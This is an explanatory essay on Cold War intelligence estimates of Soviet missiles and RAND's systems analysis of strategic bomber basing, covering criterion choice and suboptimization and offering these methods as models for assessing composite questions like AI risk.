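# Intelligence Estimates and RAND Systems Analysis as Models for Judging Questions That Span Many Fields, Including AI Risk

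## Questions that no single specialty can answer, and two professions built for them

Intelligence estimating and systems analysis are methods of answering policy questions that span many fields. Both developed in the United States early in the Cold War, estimating inside the government's intelligence agencies and systems analysis at the RAND Corporation, a California research organization that worked mostly for the Air Force. In the late 1950s the estimators had to judge how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union would have by 1961. A few years earlier, RAND's analysts had to work out where the United States should base its bombers. Both are composite questions, meaning that the answer depends on evidence from several specialties and on how their findings fit together. An integrative judgment is the single conclusion that someone draws from those findings.

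### The missile question

The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lays out its evidence in an annex. Missile engineers established, largely from photographs and monitored test flights at the Tyuratam range in Kazakhstan, that the Soviet missile was about twice as bulky as the American Atlas and could probably travel long distances over land only by rail. Specialists on Soviet industry never identified the factory that made it, but they calculated that one large plant could have put 125 to 200 missiles into operational stock by mid-1961. Geographers and transport analysts could limit the search for launch sites to places on the rail network, which still left much of the country between Moscow and Lake Baikal. Construction specialists estimated that a site took 18 to 24 months to prepare.

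Other parts of the question had little to do with hardware. Specialists in Soviet politics had to interpret remarks such as Nikita Khrushchev's private one in late 1960 that 300 missiles were enough to "destroy" the United States. Military planners worked out how many launchers a Soviet planner would want to hit American bomber bases, command centers and cities in one salvo. Economists had priced the missiles, launching facilities and personnel for an earlier CIA estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960).

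The estimators could not calculate the number of deployed missiles from these findings. The test-range evidence was consistent with three possibilities. The Soviets might have finished developing the missile before starting on launch sites, in which case they had deployed almost nothing before 1961. They might have done both at once, or they might have built a few early sites and then begun a larger program with a simpler design. The factory calculation did not help to choose among these, because the estimators believed that launch sites, rather than missile production, now limited deployment. They had not positively identified any launch site away from the test range. That could mean there were few sites or that Soviet secrecy was working, and the estimators said they could not tell which.

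What one finding implied could also depend on another. The United States Intelligence Board, the committee of intelligence chiefs that approved the 1960 estimate, pointed out in the foreword that Soviet planners who expected better accuracy could reach a given goal with fewer missiles, because each target would need fewer shots. The Air Force's intelligence chief rated the missile's performance higher than his colleagues did, yet he predicted a larger force than they did from 1962 onward, because he thought Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would keep building until they had it. Predicting whether better missiles would lead to a smaller or larger force therefore required a judgment about Soviet aims, which engineers had no special competence to make.

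Sherman Kent, the historian who ran the estimates office, wrote in a briefing note of February 1961 that the agencies stood on "reasonably firm ground" about the missile's performance, where many outside scientists and engineers had checked their views, but on "very different ground" about production and deployment (the note survives in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, 1970). He would have preferred to give no numbers, but he thought the threat too serious to leave them out. His unease was justified. That September, an estimate of 10 to 25 launchers replaced the forecast of 140 to 200 for mid-1961. Howard Stoertz, the CIA officer who reviewed the episode in 1968, found that the agencies had gone wrong by expecting Soviet leaders to order a faster deployment than they did.

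### The bomber question

RAND began its work on the bombers in the summer of 1951 to answer questions from the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff. The full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), is built around four distances: from a base to its targets, to the best points for entering Soviet air defenses, to its source of supply, and to the places from which Soviet forces could attack it.

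Each distance required a different kind of expertise. Aircraft engineers knew how fast a bomber's weight and cost grow with its design range. Air-defense specialists could estimate how many planes fighters would shoot down along a given route. The study also needed construction data, estimates of how quickly a damaged base would recover, supply costs, and some view of which countries would let the United States use their airfields and for what. The core team was small and got much of this informally from colleagues or from other RAND studies of missiles, aircraft and air defense.

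Experts on each distance would have chosen different locations as best. Moving a base closer to the Soviet Union shortens the flight and allows a smaller, cheaper bomber, but it also makes the parked bombers easier to attack. Moving the base back to the United States makes them safer on the ground, but they then need either tankers or much larger airframes, which are easier to intercept. Arctic bases had good routes to targets in northern Russia, but construction there could cost five or more times as much as elsewhere.

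The Air Force also could not choose base locations first and leave the other decisions for later. Wohlstetter and his colleagues found that for some combinations of base and aircraft it was best to send only part of the force and hold a large reserve, while for others it was best to send every available bomber. The choice of base therefore affected both how to fight and which bomber to buy. Some considerations did reinforce each other. Doubts about allies were a reason to spread bases over several countries, which also made the bases harder to destroy. The team weighed all this by comparing complete base systems, and recommended keeping the bombers at home and refueling them on the ground overseas.

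### All-source analysis and the estimates office

The profession that produced the missile estimates is all-source analysis, which combines every available kind of evidence, such as photographs, intercepts, agents' reports and published material. Before the Second World War the United States had no office for this. The Army and the Navy each had an intelligence service, and the Navy's did no estimating until 1937, according to Harold Ford's *Estimative Intelligence* (1993). Ford was a career estimator writing about his own profession, though he is frank about its failures.

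The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 changed official opinion. The Army, the Navy and the State Department had each held part of the evidence, and nobody had the job of putting it together. After an investigation, a joint committee of Congress recommended a unified and permanent intelligence effort in 1946. Congress and President Truman created the Central Intelligence Agency the following year and deliberately made it independent of the Cabinet departments and the military services, according to the agency's own account, *Creating the CIA*. Kent later argued that a service's budget interests tended to influence its estimates of Soviet forces, so that an Air Force wanting more bombers was likely to overestimate the number of Soviet bombers.

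The analytic side already had a model. During the war, the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's forerunner, had run a research branch that recruited scholars from more than 35 universities, including historians, economists, psychologists, anthropologists and mapmakers. Truman disbanded the OSS in 1945, and many of the scholars went home.

Some of them came back only after a second surprise, North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950. In a memorandum circulated six days earlier, the CIA had judged that the North was strong enough to take Seoul but had not addressed whether it intended to try. That autumn Truman's new intelligence director, General Walter Bedell Smith, introduced the national intelligence estimate (NIE), a formal judgment on a major question that the agencies agree on jointly, with their dissents recorded. On November 20 he set up the Office of National Estimates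 to produce these estimates, with the Harvard historian William Langer as its head and Kent as deputy. The office's top body, a Board of National Estimates made up of senior generalists, took collective responsibility for its judgments.

The new system did not work immediately. On November 24 the office reported that the evidence did not show whether China had committed itself to a full-scale offensive in Korea. About 30 Chinese divisions attacked the next day. Ford still credits the office with a good record on several major subjects over the following decade, including the general caution of Soviet foreign policy.

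In 1973 the CIA's director, William Colby, abolished the office and replaced the board with about a dozen National Intelligence Officers, each an expert on one region or subject. Individual specialists, rather than a group of generalists, now had to integrate the answers to composite questions. Ford thought the quality of the work then depended too much on the individual officer. The National Intelligence Council, which took over at the start of 1980, restored some of the collective responsibility and kept the specialists.

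Since a 2004 reform, the Council has answered to the Director of National Intelligence, whose office has been shrinking. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* that a senior official there was on leave and that staff on loan had apparently returned to their home agencies. All-source analysis also depends on agencies sharing evidence. Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, cite eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter who said that sharing across the government had slowed and in some cases temporarily stopped.

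### RAND and systems analysis

RAND began because the Air Force wanted to keep its wartime scientists. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, arranged for the Douglas Aircraft Company to house a research project named RAND, short for "research and development". *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) describes how Douglas's managers came to fear that housing a privileged adviser would hurt the company's chances of selling aircraft to the Air Force, and in May 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation.

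By then it had more than two hundred professionals, trained in fields from aerodynamics and physics to economics and psychology. Engineers dominated at first. In early 1949 the missile, electronics and aircraft departments received 62 percent of the research budget, compared with 11 percent for social science and 6 percent for economics. Researchers belonged to departments much like a university's, but many projects used people from several departments.

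They started from operations research, the quantitative study of how best to use existing forces or equipment. British and American analysts had developed it during the war, and some of RAND's founders had applied it to B-29 bombing campaigns. In that kind of work, the aircraft already exist and the analyst can take most conditions as given. But RAND's client wanted advice about forces it would not have for years, so the analyst had to consider bombers that nobody had built and an opponent who would adapt to them.

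RAND used systems analysis to answer such questions. *RAND Corporation*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, defines it as a systematic comparison of alternative future courses of action by their expected costs, benefits and risks. Analysts compare whole systems because a saving in one part can raise the cost of another. For example, a cheap short-range bomber may need expensive, exposed bases. RAND's mathematicians developed new tools for this work, including methods for finding the best allocation of resources under many constraints at once.

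The first large attempt went badly. Edwin Paxson's bombing study of 1950 compared more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs to find the one that would do the most damage per dollar in a single strike. The analysis pointed to a huge fleet of cheap, old-fashioned bombers. The Air Force's pilots hated the study, and it didn't account for how little material the country had for making atomic bombs. Hounshell reports that RAND's researchers repeatedly struggled to decide what to maximize. After a study of air defense also disappointed them in 1951, they gave up on a general science of air warfare and turned to more limited problems, including the bomber bases.

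### Judging what is true and recommending what to do

The two professions differ most in what they give the policymaker. Estimators judge what is true or what others will do, and under their professional rules they do not recommend policy. Systems analysts recommend a choice, as Wohlstetter and his colleagues did by presenting a "preferred system" in the summary of their report.

For the 1960 missile estimate, the intelligence chiefs assumed that the United States would carry out its approved military programs and asked what the Soviets would do in response. The RAND team instead varied the American program, comparing the Air Force's earlier plan with four other types of base system. Stoertz noted that intelligence officers did not even compare Soviet missile forces with planned American ones. Defenders and critics of the administration made that comparison in public, using figures from the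 estimates.

In practice, each profession needed some of the other's work. To guess how many missiles the Soviets would want, estimators had to do a small systems analysis of Soviet needs, using American criteria because they did not know the Soviet ones. The RAND team needed an estimate of what Soviet bombers would be able to do by 1956 before it could rate a base as vulnerable. Intelligence estimates are easier to check than systems analyses, however. Within about eighteen months, events showed that the missile forecast was wrong, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the Air Force had based its bombers somewhere else.

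People who assess the risks of artificial intelligence face a composite question too. How likely AI is to cause a catastrophe depends on how capable the systems become, how well their developers can control them, who might misuse them, and how companies and governments respond. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, but governments still have to make decisions. Intelligence analysts and systems analysts have decades of experience with questions like this, including well-documented failures. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), also has a section on AI under technological challenges.

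## Choosing the criterion and the problem of suboptimization

A systems analyst choosing between bombers needs a criterion, a test for ranking the options. In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies* (1956), Charles Hitch complained that analysts debated their mathematical models at length but picked their criteria casually, although in his experience the criterion affected the results far more. Hitch headed RAND's economics division from 1948 to 1961, and much of RAND's thinking about criteria came from him and his fellow economists.

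### The steps of a systems analysis

Hitch's *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (1955), condensed from lectures to Air Force audiences, lists five elements of an analysis: an objective, alternative ways of reaching it, the cost of each, a model that connects them, and a criterion. One of his examples is how to get American bombers to targets deep in the Soviet Union.

The analyst first makes the objective specific enough to measure. "Win a war" is too broad, because the best air force for a thermonuclear war is not the best one for small wars on the periphery. For the bombers, the measure could be the number of targets destroyed. The analyst then collects alternatives. Medium bombers could operate from overseas bases, stop at those bases only to refuel, or refuel in the air from tankers. The Air Force could also buy bombers large enough to fly the whole way. Hitch thought that prompting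 people to invent better systems might be the most valuable thing an analysis did.

The cost model has to cover buying and operating everything a system needs. Hitch's RAND colleague Roland McKean explained in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (1953) that the cost of using something is whatever else one could have done with it. Trucks a firm already owns are not free if another department could use them, and the price the firm originally paid is irrelevant.

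The effectiveness model estimates how much of the objective each system would achieve. The number of cases to consider grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables with two possible values each give 1,024 combinations, and with four values each they give more than a million. A wartime analyst choosing a formation for existing B-17s might face no more than sixteen cases, but an analyst looking ten years ahead has to drop or combine most of the variables, largely by judgment. Hitch suspected that most analyses that went wrong did so at this point, either by obscuring the question with useless detail or by leaving out something critical.

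After estimating costs and effects, the analyst ranks the options by the criterion and tests whether the ranking holds under other assumptions. Hitch argued against relying on best guesses because, if an analysis depends on ten of them and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6 percent. A bomber force that depends on overseas bases may be the best choice if allies permit the bases and a very bad one if they don't. The analyst therefore looks for a system that does nearly as well with the bases and tolerably without them, such as bombers that normally use overseas bases but can fly from the United States with aerial refueling. If no such system exists, he can calculate what it would cost to insure against losing the bases, for instance by buying some very long-range aircraft, and let the Air Force decide whether to pay.

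The analysis may also show that the objective was wrong, in which case the analyst has to start over. According to the outline of RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (1958), a good analysis starts and ends with the Air Force's objectives but may refine them along the way. *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968), a textbook that grew out of RAND's courses for officers and officials, divides the work into formulation, search, evaluation and interpretation.

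### Why a part needs a criterion that fits the whole

Nobody can compare all of an air force's possible choices at once. Different levels of the organization make different decisions, and an analyst usually works on those of one level. Suboptimization means optimizing one part of a problem by a criterion that may conflict with the goal of the whole. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, argued that the usefulness of operations research depends on how shrewdly analysts choose criteria, and that calculating with the wrong criterion is "equivalent to answering the wrong questions". In practice, he argued, analysts often took the first plausible criterion that came to mind.

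McKean elaborated Hitch's argument in a lecture that April, using a company as his example. The sales department tries to maximize sales per dollar of selling expense, the production department to minimize cost per unit, and a foreman to minimize rejected parts. Each can succeed and still reduce the company's profit. The trouble often comes from costs and gains that fall on somebody else. A delivery department comparing trucks with rail freight may count only its own expenses and overlook that owning trucks could give the company more freedom in choosing where to build a plant.

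Hitch made the same point about war with an example about convoys. The mathematician Bernard Koopman had suggested judging a screen of escort ships by the probability that it kept enemy submarines from getting through. Hitch replied that the best way to minimize penetrations was probably to keep all the ships in harbor. If the analyst rules that out, the criterion favors extremely dense screens. But the escorts were there to get war cargo across the Atlantic, and a navy with a limited number of them can form only a few dense screens, so it may not be able to move enough shipping. Hitch warned that an analyst who has to keep adding restrictions to stop a criterion from giving absurd answers probably has the wrong criterion.

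The error is harder to spot when the lower-level result looks good. In the early 1950s the Air Defense Command estimated that one type of interceptor had a 50 percent chance of shooting down a bomber it intercepted, much better than anything in the Second World War. RAND's analysts looked at the whole defense and found that getting an interceptor into position to fire cost so much that even lavish armament would add little to the total. More armament would raise the probability of a kill by nearly half, while its weight would reduce the aircraft's performance by about 5 percent. Hitch admitted that some officers had worked this out without analysis, but the doctrine did not change until RAND presented its analysis.

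Some problems are easier than others to analyze separately from the whole. Hitch thought that if the Air Force was going to keep part of its bomber force at home anyway, an analyst could treat the choice between larger bombers and air refueling on its own, because that choice has little effect on air defense or on relations with allies. The choice between home and overseas bases, which Wohlstetter's team had studied, affects both. An analyst can still optimize that choice for the bomber command alone, but has to say that the answer covers only some of what matters.

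### Fixed budget, fixed effect and the ratio between them

When analysts can measure both gains and costs in money, McKean's general rule is to choose the option with the largest difference of gains minus costs. In military problems they usually can't, because nobody knows how many dollars a destroyed target is worth. They can instead fix either the cost or the effect. Let E be a system's effect, such as targets destroyed, and C its cost.

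- **Fixed budget:** choose the system with the largest E, subject to C ≤ B, where B is the budget.
- **Fixed effect:** choose the system with the smallest C, subject to E ≥ T, where T is the required effect.

Hitch pointed out that the two rules are logically equivalent when the scale of attack is the same. Analysts were often tempted to choose the system with the largest ratio E/C instead. Hitch and McKean warned in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960) that analysts who rely on a ratio can overlook the absolute size of the gain or the cost.

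The following numbers are invented. Suppose the Air Force can buy one of three bomber systems, each available only as a complete package.

| System | Cost ($ billion) | Targets destroyed | Targets per $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Medium | 4 | 60 | 15 |
| Large | 8 | 90 | 11.25 |

With a budget of $8 billion, the Air Force would choose the large system under the fixed-budget rule. If it needs to destroy at least 50 targets, it would choose the medium system under the fixed-effect rule. Under the ratio rule, it would choose the small system even if the war plan required destroying 90 targets, although that system destroys only 20 and leaves most of the budget unspent.

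The ratio would be harmless if the Air Force could buy eight small systems and destroy 160 targets with them. Real forces rarely scale like that, because they hit the easiest targets first and the supply of bombs is limited.

The fixed-budget and fixed-effect rules give different answers here only because the example sets them at different scales. If the required effect is 90 targets, the large system is best under both. Neither rule determines how much the Air Force should spend, which depends on what additional targets are worth. Moving from the small to the medium system destroys 40 more targets for $3 billion, or $75 million each. Moving from the medium to the large system costs about $133 million per additional target. If a destroyed target is worth $100 million to the country, the medium system is best under McKean's rule of gains minus costs.

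### Paxson's bombing study

Edwin Paxson's 1950 bombing study was meant both to advise the Air Force and to help build a general theory of "military worth" that would measure the excess of return over cost in any military operation. Barry Watts, a former Air Force officer who served two tours in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, traces this ambition to the mathematician Warren Weaver in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (2017).

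Paxson's team tried to put every part of an atomic attack into equations, and the complications multiplied. When they modeled duels between bombers and interceptors, they calculated that an interceptor in a given position would shoot down the bomber 60 percent of the time. During the Second World War, interceptors in the same position had shot down the bomber 2 percent of the time.

In 1949 RAND's president, Franklin Collbohm, pressed the team to finish, and Paxson narrowed the problem to finding which bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in the first strike, given a fixed amount of fissile material and a fixed budget for buying and running the force for four years. The team ranked the options by damage for a fixed cost, by damage per pound of aircraft lost, and by damage per aircrew lost. All three criteria led to turboprop bombers without aerial refueling, but the recommended weight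 depended on the criterion. Ranking by damage per aircrew lost led to an aircraft of about 170,000 pounds, nearly 60 percent heavier than the 107,000-pound aircraft that ranked best on the other two.

Damage divided by a fixed cost gives the same ranking as damage alone, so the team was using the sound fixed-budget rule there. The weakness was that they credited a bomber only for damage in one initial strike and, under this rule, disregarded losses. They gave no credit to an aircraft for surviving to fly again, being useful in a smaller war, or being easy to improve later. The two measures based on losses also had the weakness of any ratio, since taken alone they can rank a small, cautious raid highly even if it destroys little.

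Other assumptions soon went out of date. The team assumed that the United States would have only atomic bombs as late as 1960, but the country tested a thermonuclear device in 1952 and had hydrogen bombs in service by 1955. The team also worked under a tight defense budget, which President Truman had proposed to hold to $14.3 billion for fiscal 1950. After North Korea invaded South Korea, the Defense Department's budget authority grew to more than $47 billion for 1951. Hounshell faults the study for ignoring the shortage of bomb material, but the problem statement that Watts quotes fixes an amount, so the team at least treated the material as limited, whatever quantity they assumed.

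The Air Force rejected the recommendation, having already ordered its first jet bomber, the B-47, and settled on an all-jet design for the B-52. The rejection doesn't prove the criterion wrong, because the pilots wanted high-performance aircraft anyway, and some senior officers had sympathized with the cheaper option before the Korean War. Watts thinks the B-52's long career largely vindicates the Air Force. That career at least illustrates a kind of value that damage in a single strike leaves out, although nobody in 1950 could have known the B-52 would still be flying in the next century.

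Watts contrasts Paxson's work with a ten-page 1948 RAND report on air defense by a group under the engineer James Lipp. The group took preventing a major war as a central purpose of American policy and declined to recommend any particular defense system. They argued that money spent on a first-class intelligence system would buy more air defense than the same money spent on any defense they could think of. Watts admires the group for asking the right question, but the historian David Jardini thought their report was as mired in complexity as the bombing study.

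### What RAND learned

By 1955 RAND had struggled with criteria for eight years, with what Hitch called "at best, moderate success". It had found criteria to avoid but few generally useful rules for choosing good ones. Its analysts began to write down their mistakes. In 1957 Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann wrote a list titled "Ten Common Pitfalls", and RAND's *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959) stressed that formulating the problem is crucial and that the question matters more than the model.

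In Quade and Boucher's textbook, Edward Quade lists more than a dozen fallacies, including spending too little effort on formulating the problem, concentrating too much on the model, neglecting the question, and using side issues as criteria. Another is focusing on statistical uncertainty, the chance variation that would remain even if the analyst knew every important average. Hitch had called elaborate treatments of it "an expensive frill" in long-range studies, because it usually matters much less than not knowing who the enemy will be or whether a weapon will work. Kahn later applied the same thinking outside defense in *Ways To Go Wrong*, written with Wiener, which puts overly narrow criteria first among ten reasons why social decisions turn out badly.

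Hitch also described how analysts avoided choosing a criterion. Some let the client choose it, although no scientist would let a client define the problem in the scientist's own field. Others wrote down every measure they could think of, had a computer optimize for each, and then took a kind of majority vote or gave all the answers to a confused client. Paxson's use of three separate rankings came close to this second approach.

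### Does the analyst have to know the highest goal?

An obvious objection to Hitch's advice is that analysts seem to need to know the goal of the whole before they can choose a lower-level criterion that fits it. Hitch himself said there was no clear and usable statement of national objectives, or even of the Air Force's own. McKean's standard was especially demanding because he wanted analysts to use the criterion that top executives would adopt if they examined the problem themselves.

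Hitch replied that an analyst does not have to solve global problems "in order to recognize their general features", and can tell good criteria from very bad ones without finding the best. The convoy example supports him. An analyst does not need to know how the war should end to reject a criterion that keeps ships in harbor, because everyone agrees that cargo has to cross the Atlantic.

Economics offered a second way around the objection. In a market, prices show what a firm's resources are worth elsewhere, so its managers can often make sensible choices without understanding the whole economy. *A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization* (Marshall, 1953) proved, for a simple case, the theorem behind Hitch's "Golden Rule" for allocating scarce resources. McKean saw promise and limits in applying this approach to the armed forces. Soldiers who buy their clothing from an allowance will probably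 take care of it, as the Defense Department wants. If they also had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from the same allowance, they might economize in ways the department would not want.

Neither answer works well when people disagree about the goal itself. An analyst choosing the composition of the Air Force for the next ten years has to weigh a large war against small ones, so the general features of the problem are themselves in dispute. Hitch accepted this, and wrote that in such cases the analyst can only say which system to choose for each purpose and leave the choice of purpose to others. He later asked more of analysts. In *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies* (1960), he held that there is no essential difference between means and ends, and that an analyst may often be unable to help with low-level problems without also working on the higher-level ones.

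## The RAND study of where to base strategic bombers

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help choose sites for new overseas bomber bases. Carl Builder, a RAND defense analyst, wrote in an essay for RAND's *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996) that the Air Force expected a list of bases that would make its bombers as effective as possible, and that its planners assumed they would have enough warning to launch before the Soviets did. Albert Wohlstetter, Fred Hoffman, Robert Lutz and Henry Rowen instead asked which base system would leave the United States with the most power to strike back if the Soviets attacked first.

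Builder slightly overstates the contrast, because the Air Force had not ignored the danger. It planned to keep most of its bombers in the United States until war began and to fly them off their bases if warning came in time. But it had made this plan when the Soviets had few atomic bombs. Wohlstetter and colleagues assumed that by 1956 Soviet bombers would strike first and keep attacking the bases while the American force tried to carry out its own campaign.

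The RAND analysts compared base systems by the cost of destroying most of a fixed set of Soviet industrial targets within two months. The set they used most often had 100 aiming points, which covered much of Soviet steel, petroleum, nitrogen, aircraft engine and motor vehicle production. They also calculated how many targets each system could destroy for $40 billion. A bomber lost on its own airfield counted as a cost under both measures, because the Air Force would have to buy another to do its job.

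### The systems compared

The study started from the Air Force's program for 1956, which included about 1,600 B-47 medium jet bombers, 300 older B-36 heavy bombers and 720 tankers. A B-47 could fly out about 1,750 nautical miles and return without refueling. Bases in the United States were 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from the targets along realistic routes, so almost all the B-47s would move to a network of some 82 overseas bases when war began. About 32 of these would be operating bases, where bombers would return after each strike and stay until the next one. Most of the others would be stopping places.

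The team compared four other arrangements:

- Bombers use the planned overseas operating bases, but with more radar and antiaircraft weapons, underground fuel tanks and widely spaced parking.
- Bombers use overseas operating bases farther from the Soviet Union, with more tankers to make up the distance.
- Bombers stay on American bases and refuel only in the air.
- Bombers stay on American bases and land overseas just long enough to refuel, with a few tankers to help them reach the most distant targets.

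All of these options kept the bombers in the United States in peacetime and used some tankers. They differed mainly in where the bombers would spend the time between strikes.

### How the distances interacted

The team first considered only the distance to the targets, which favored bases as close to the Soviet Union as possible. With air refueling, a B-47 system cost three times as much at a radius of 3,600 nautical miles as at its normal radius, and ten times as much at 5,200 miles. Ground refueling was far cheaper. Building and running a refueling base added about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a B-47 wing based in the United States, not counting the costs of defending the base and repairing damage.

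Bombers flying directly from the United States would reach the Soviet Union from the north, where summer daylight would make them easier for Soviet fighters to find. If every attack came that way, the Soviets could also concentrate their fighters there. Overseas refueling bases would let the bombers come from several directions, including from the south in darkness, so the Soviets would have to spread their fighters out.

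The team combined the air-defense estimates with the tanker calculations and found that the air-refueled force should take a longer route with less time over Soviet defenses, rather than the direct route, which needed the fewest tankers per bomber. Minimizing tankers per bomber was a case of suboptimization, because the longer route used more tankers for each bomber but lost fewer bombers, so the whole campaign needed fewer of both.

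Operating from overseas added more than 50 percent to the peacetime cost of a bomber wing, but a longer supply route to an overseas base raised the cost only moderately. The Air Force could also make distance matter less by stocking refueling bases with fuel in advance, so that they would not depend on shipping in the first months of a war.

The danger of Soviet attack reversed the initial preference for close bases. The team estimated that, with 1956 defenses and too little warning, 120 Soviet bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers in the United States. Adequate warning would reduce the loss to less than 20 percent, because most of the planes could take off before the attack. Most overseas bases could not expect that much warning, since about five-sixths of them were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor. Far more Soviet aircraft could also reach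 the overseas bases.

Moving the overseas bases back to intermediate distances required many tankers and still left the bombers exposed. Greater distance would reduce the number of sorties the Soviets could fly, which would help a lot against ordinary bombs, but a single atomic bomb could destroy most of the aircraft on a base. The risk dropped sharply only well inside the American radar network, where the crews would have time to get away.

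The team also looked at ways to protect bombers on the ground. Spreading out the parked aircraft would cut losses from a 40-kiloton bomb from 80 to 22 percent, but a 320-kiloton bomb would still destroy 70 percent of them. The Soviets could counter additional bases by building more bombs. Keeping visits short was more reliable than either dispersal or extra bases. Bombers would stay at refueling bases near Soviet territory only two or three hours, at irregular times, and the Air Force could use feints and dummy aircraft to draw attacks onto empty fields. Even at the busiest hour, only a small part of the force would be at risk.

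These results depended on work by people outside the core team. J. J. O'Sullivan supplied construction data and some of the estimates of how quickly bases could recover from damage. J. F. Digby and E. J. Barlow advised on air defense, and M. L. Centers helped work out the flight paths. Another RAND group, led by R. L. Belzer, independently confirmed the findings about bombers in the United States. The team also had help from officers at Air Force headquarters and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the bombers.

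### The costs and the recommendation

The table gives the three-year cost, in billions of dollars, of a B-47 force able to destroy the industrial targets while the Soviets attacked its bases. The figures exclude the value of what the Air Force already had.

| Base system | 30 Soviet bombs | 120 Soviet bombs | 240 Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bases, ground refueling overseas | 18.3 | 22.3 | 30.2 |
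| Strengthened overseas operating bases | 28.4 | 42.5 | 59.8 |
| US bases, air refueling only | 36.0 | 41.8 | 59.6 |
| Intermediate bases around the Soviet Union | 32.0 | 50.2 | – |

Ground refueling was the cheapest system at every level of attack. The overseas system did reasonably well against 30 bombs, but its cost rose quickly as the Soviets used more. Against 120 bombs, it needed 1,500 extra B-47s to replace those destroyed on the ground, compared with 395 for the ground-refueled force. Against 240 bombs, it needed 3,020 extra B-47s, compared with 913. In the 240-bomb case, the team assumed that the Soviets would deliver two strikes for every one by the damaged overseas force.

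The differences were larger with a fixed budget. With $40 billion and against the middle level of attack, the ground-refueled force could destroy 501 targets, the overseas force 165 and the air-refueled force 88. Most of the ground-refueled force's budget could go to bombers, and sending many at once could overwhelm the Soviet defenses. The other two forces needed much more money for tankers, supplies, defenses or replacements.

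One argument for overseas bases was that bombers could fly more often from them. *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1952) examined whether it mattered that an overseas force might manage more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period. The full study found that even if each overseas bomber flew twice as often, the ground-refueled force would destroy targets faster for the same money, because it would have more bombers and lose fewer of them on the ground.

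The team then tested what would happen if its assumptions were wrong. If Soviet capabilities were higher than planners had expected, the ground-refueled force would still destroy about 260 targets, compared with 67 for the overseas force and 13 for the air-refueled one. The team also considered the loss of every overseas base, including those in Canada. In that case, the ground-refueled force could still destroy 206 targets, more than the air-refueled force could destroy under normal conditions. To do so, it would convert some B-47s into tankers and send the others on one-way missions, and the surviving crews would have to head for the nearest neutral country.

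The team therefore recommended the ground-refueled system, with air refueling as a supplement and as a backup in case the bases were lost. They also wanted wider radar coverage, faster evacuation and better protection for fuel and other essential equipment. Most of the planned overseas sites would still be useful as refueling stops.

The recommendation had limits, some of which the team pointed out. The team took the bombers as given and did not try to work out which targets were most worth destroying. RAND's *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis* (1952) had already noted that the value of a base system depends partly on where the targets are. Overseas operating bases had advantages for slowing a Soviet advance into Western Europe, or for a conventional war like the one in Korea. The team answered that the Air Force could convert refueling bases into operating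 bases if it needed them.

### What the Air Force did with it

The Air Force took the work seriously well before the full report came out in April 1954. In 1952, its chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, asked RAND to speed up the study. RAND finished this phase in 1953 and gave extensive briefings on it at Air Force headquarters and several commands, according to RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956). An Air Staff committee completed its own analysis of the study in September 1953. Builder recalled that many officers disliked the proposal and that the researchers made themselves unpopular by pressing it so hard.

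Early in 1954 the Air Force began to move away from sending all its medium bombers to overseas operating bases. By the time the full report appeared, the Air Force had adopted the refueling-base idea for some medium bomber wings. The timing suggests that RAND's briefings had some effect, but Wohlstetter and his colleagues attributed the changes to the growing Soviet stockpile and did not claim credit for RAND. The Air Force had also planned all along to keep its heavy bombers on American bases and use overseas fields mainly as stopping places. RAND's proposal extended this practice to the much larger B-47 force and shortened the time bombers would spend on the ground.

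The Air Force did not adopt everything RAND recommended. In 1956 RAND found that the warning system still had large gaps and that SAC still reacted too slowly to evacuate its bombers in time. It recommended about fifty measures, including better radar coverage and a faster decision to evacuate, both of which the team had asked for in 1954. The measures would together cost about 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defense. RAND's analysts also complained that official war games were misleading because the organizers assumed how much warning SAC would get and did not let the attacker try to avoid the radar.

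The savings are harder to establish. In a 1966 profile of RAND's president, Time reported that the Pentagon had abandoned its overseas SAC bases after a RAND study, saving $1 billion a year. If Time's account refers to the basing study, it is badly garbled, because it describes a warning about Soviet missiles, while the 1954 study dealt with bombers and recommended keeping overseas sites for refueling.

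The study's figures don't show that the Air Force saved money, either. The ground-refueled force was about $20 billion cheaper than the overseas force in the middle case, but that overseas force included 2,793 B-47s, compared with roughly 1,600 in the Air Force's program. The Air Force could not save money by canceling aircraft it had not planned to buy. The more plausible benefit was that the bombers it did buy were more likely to survive.

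### Was the Soviet threat realistic?

The case for the study also depends on whether the Soviets could have carried out the attacks it assumed. The team expected the Soviet long-range force of 1956 to consist mainly of the TU-4, a propeller bomber that could reach SAC's American bases on a one-way mission but could not return without refueling. The team admitted that it had "no reliable knowledge" of what the Soviets would be able to do in 1956, which is why it tested such different numbers of bombs.

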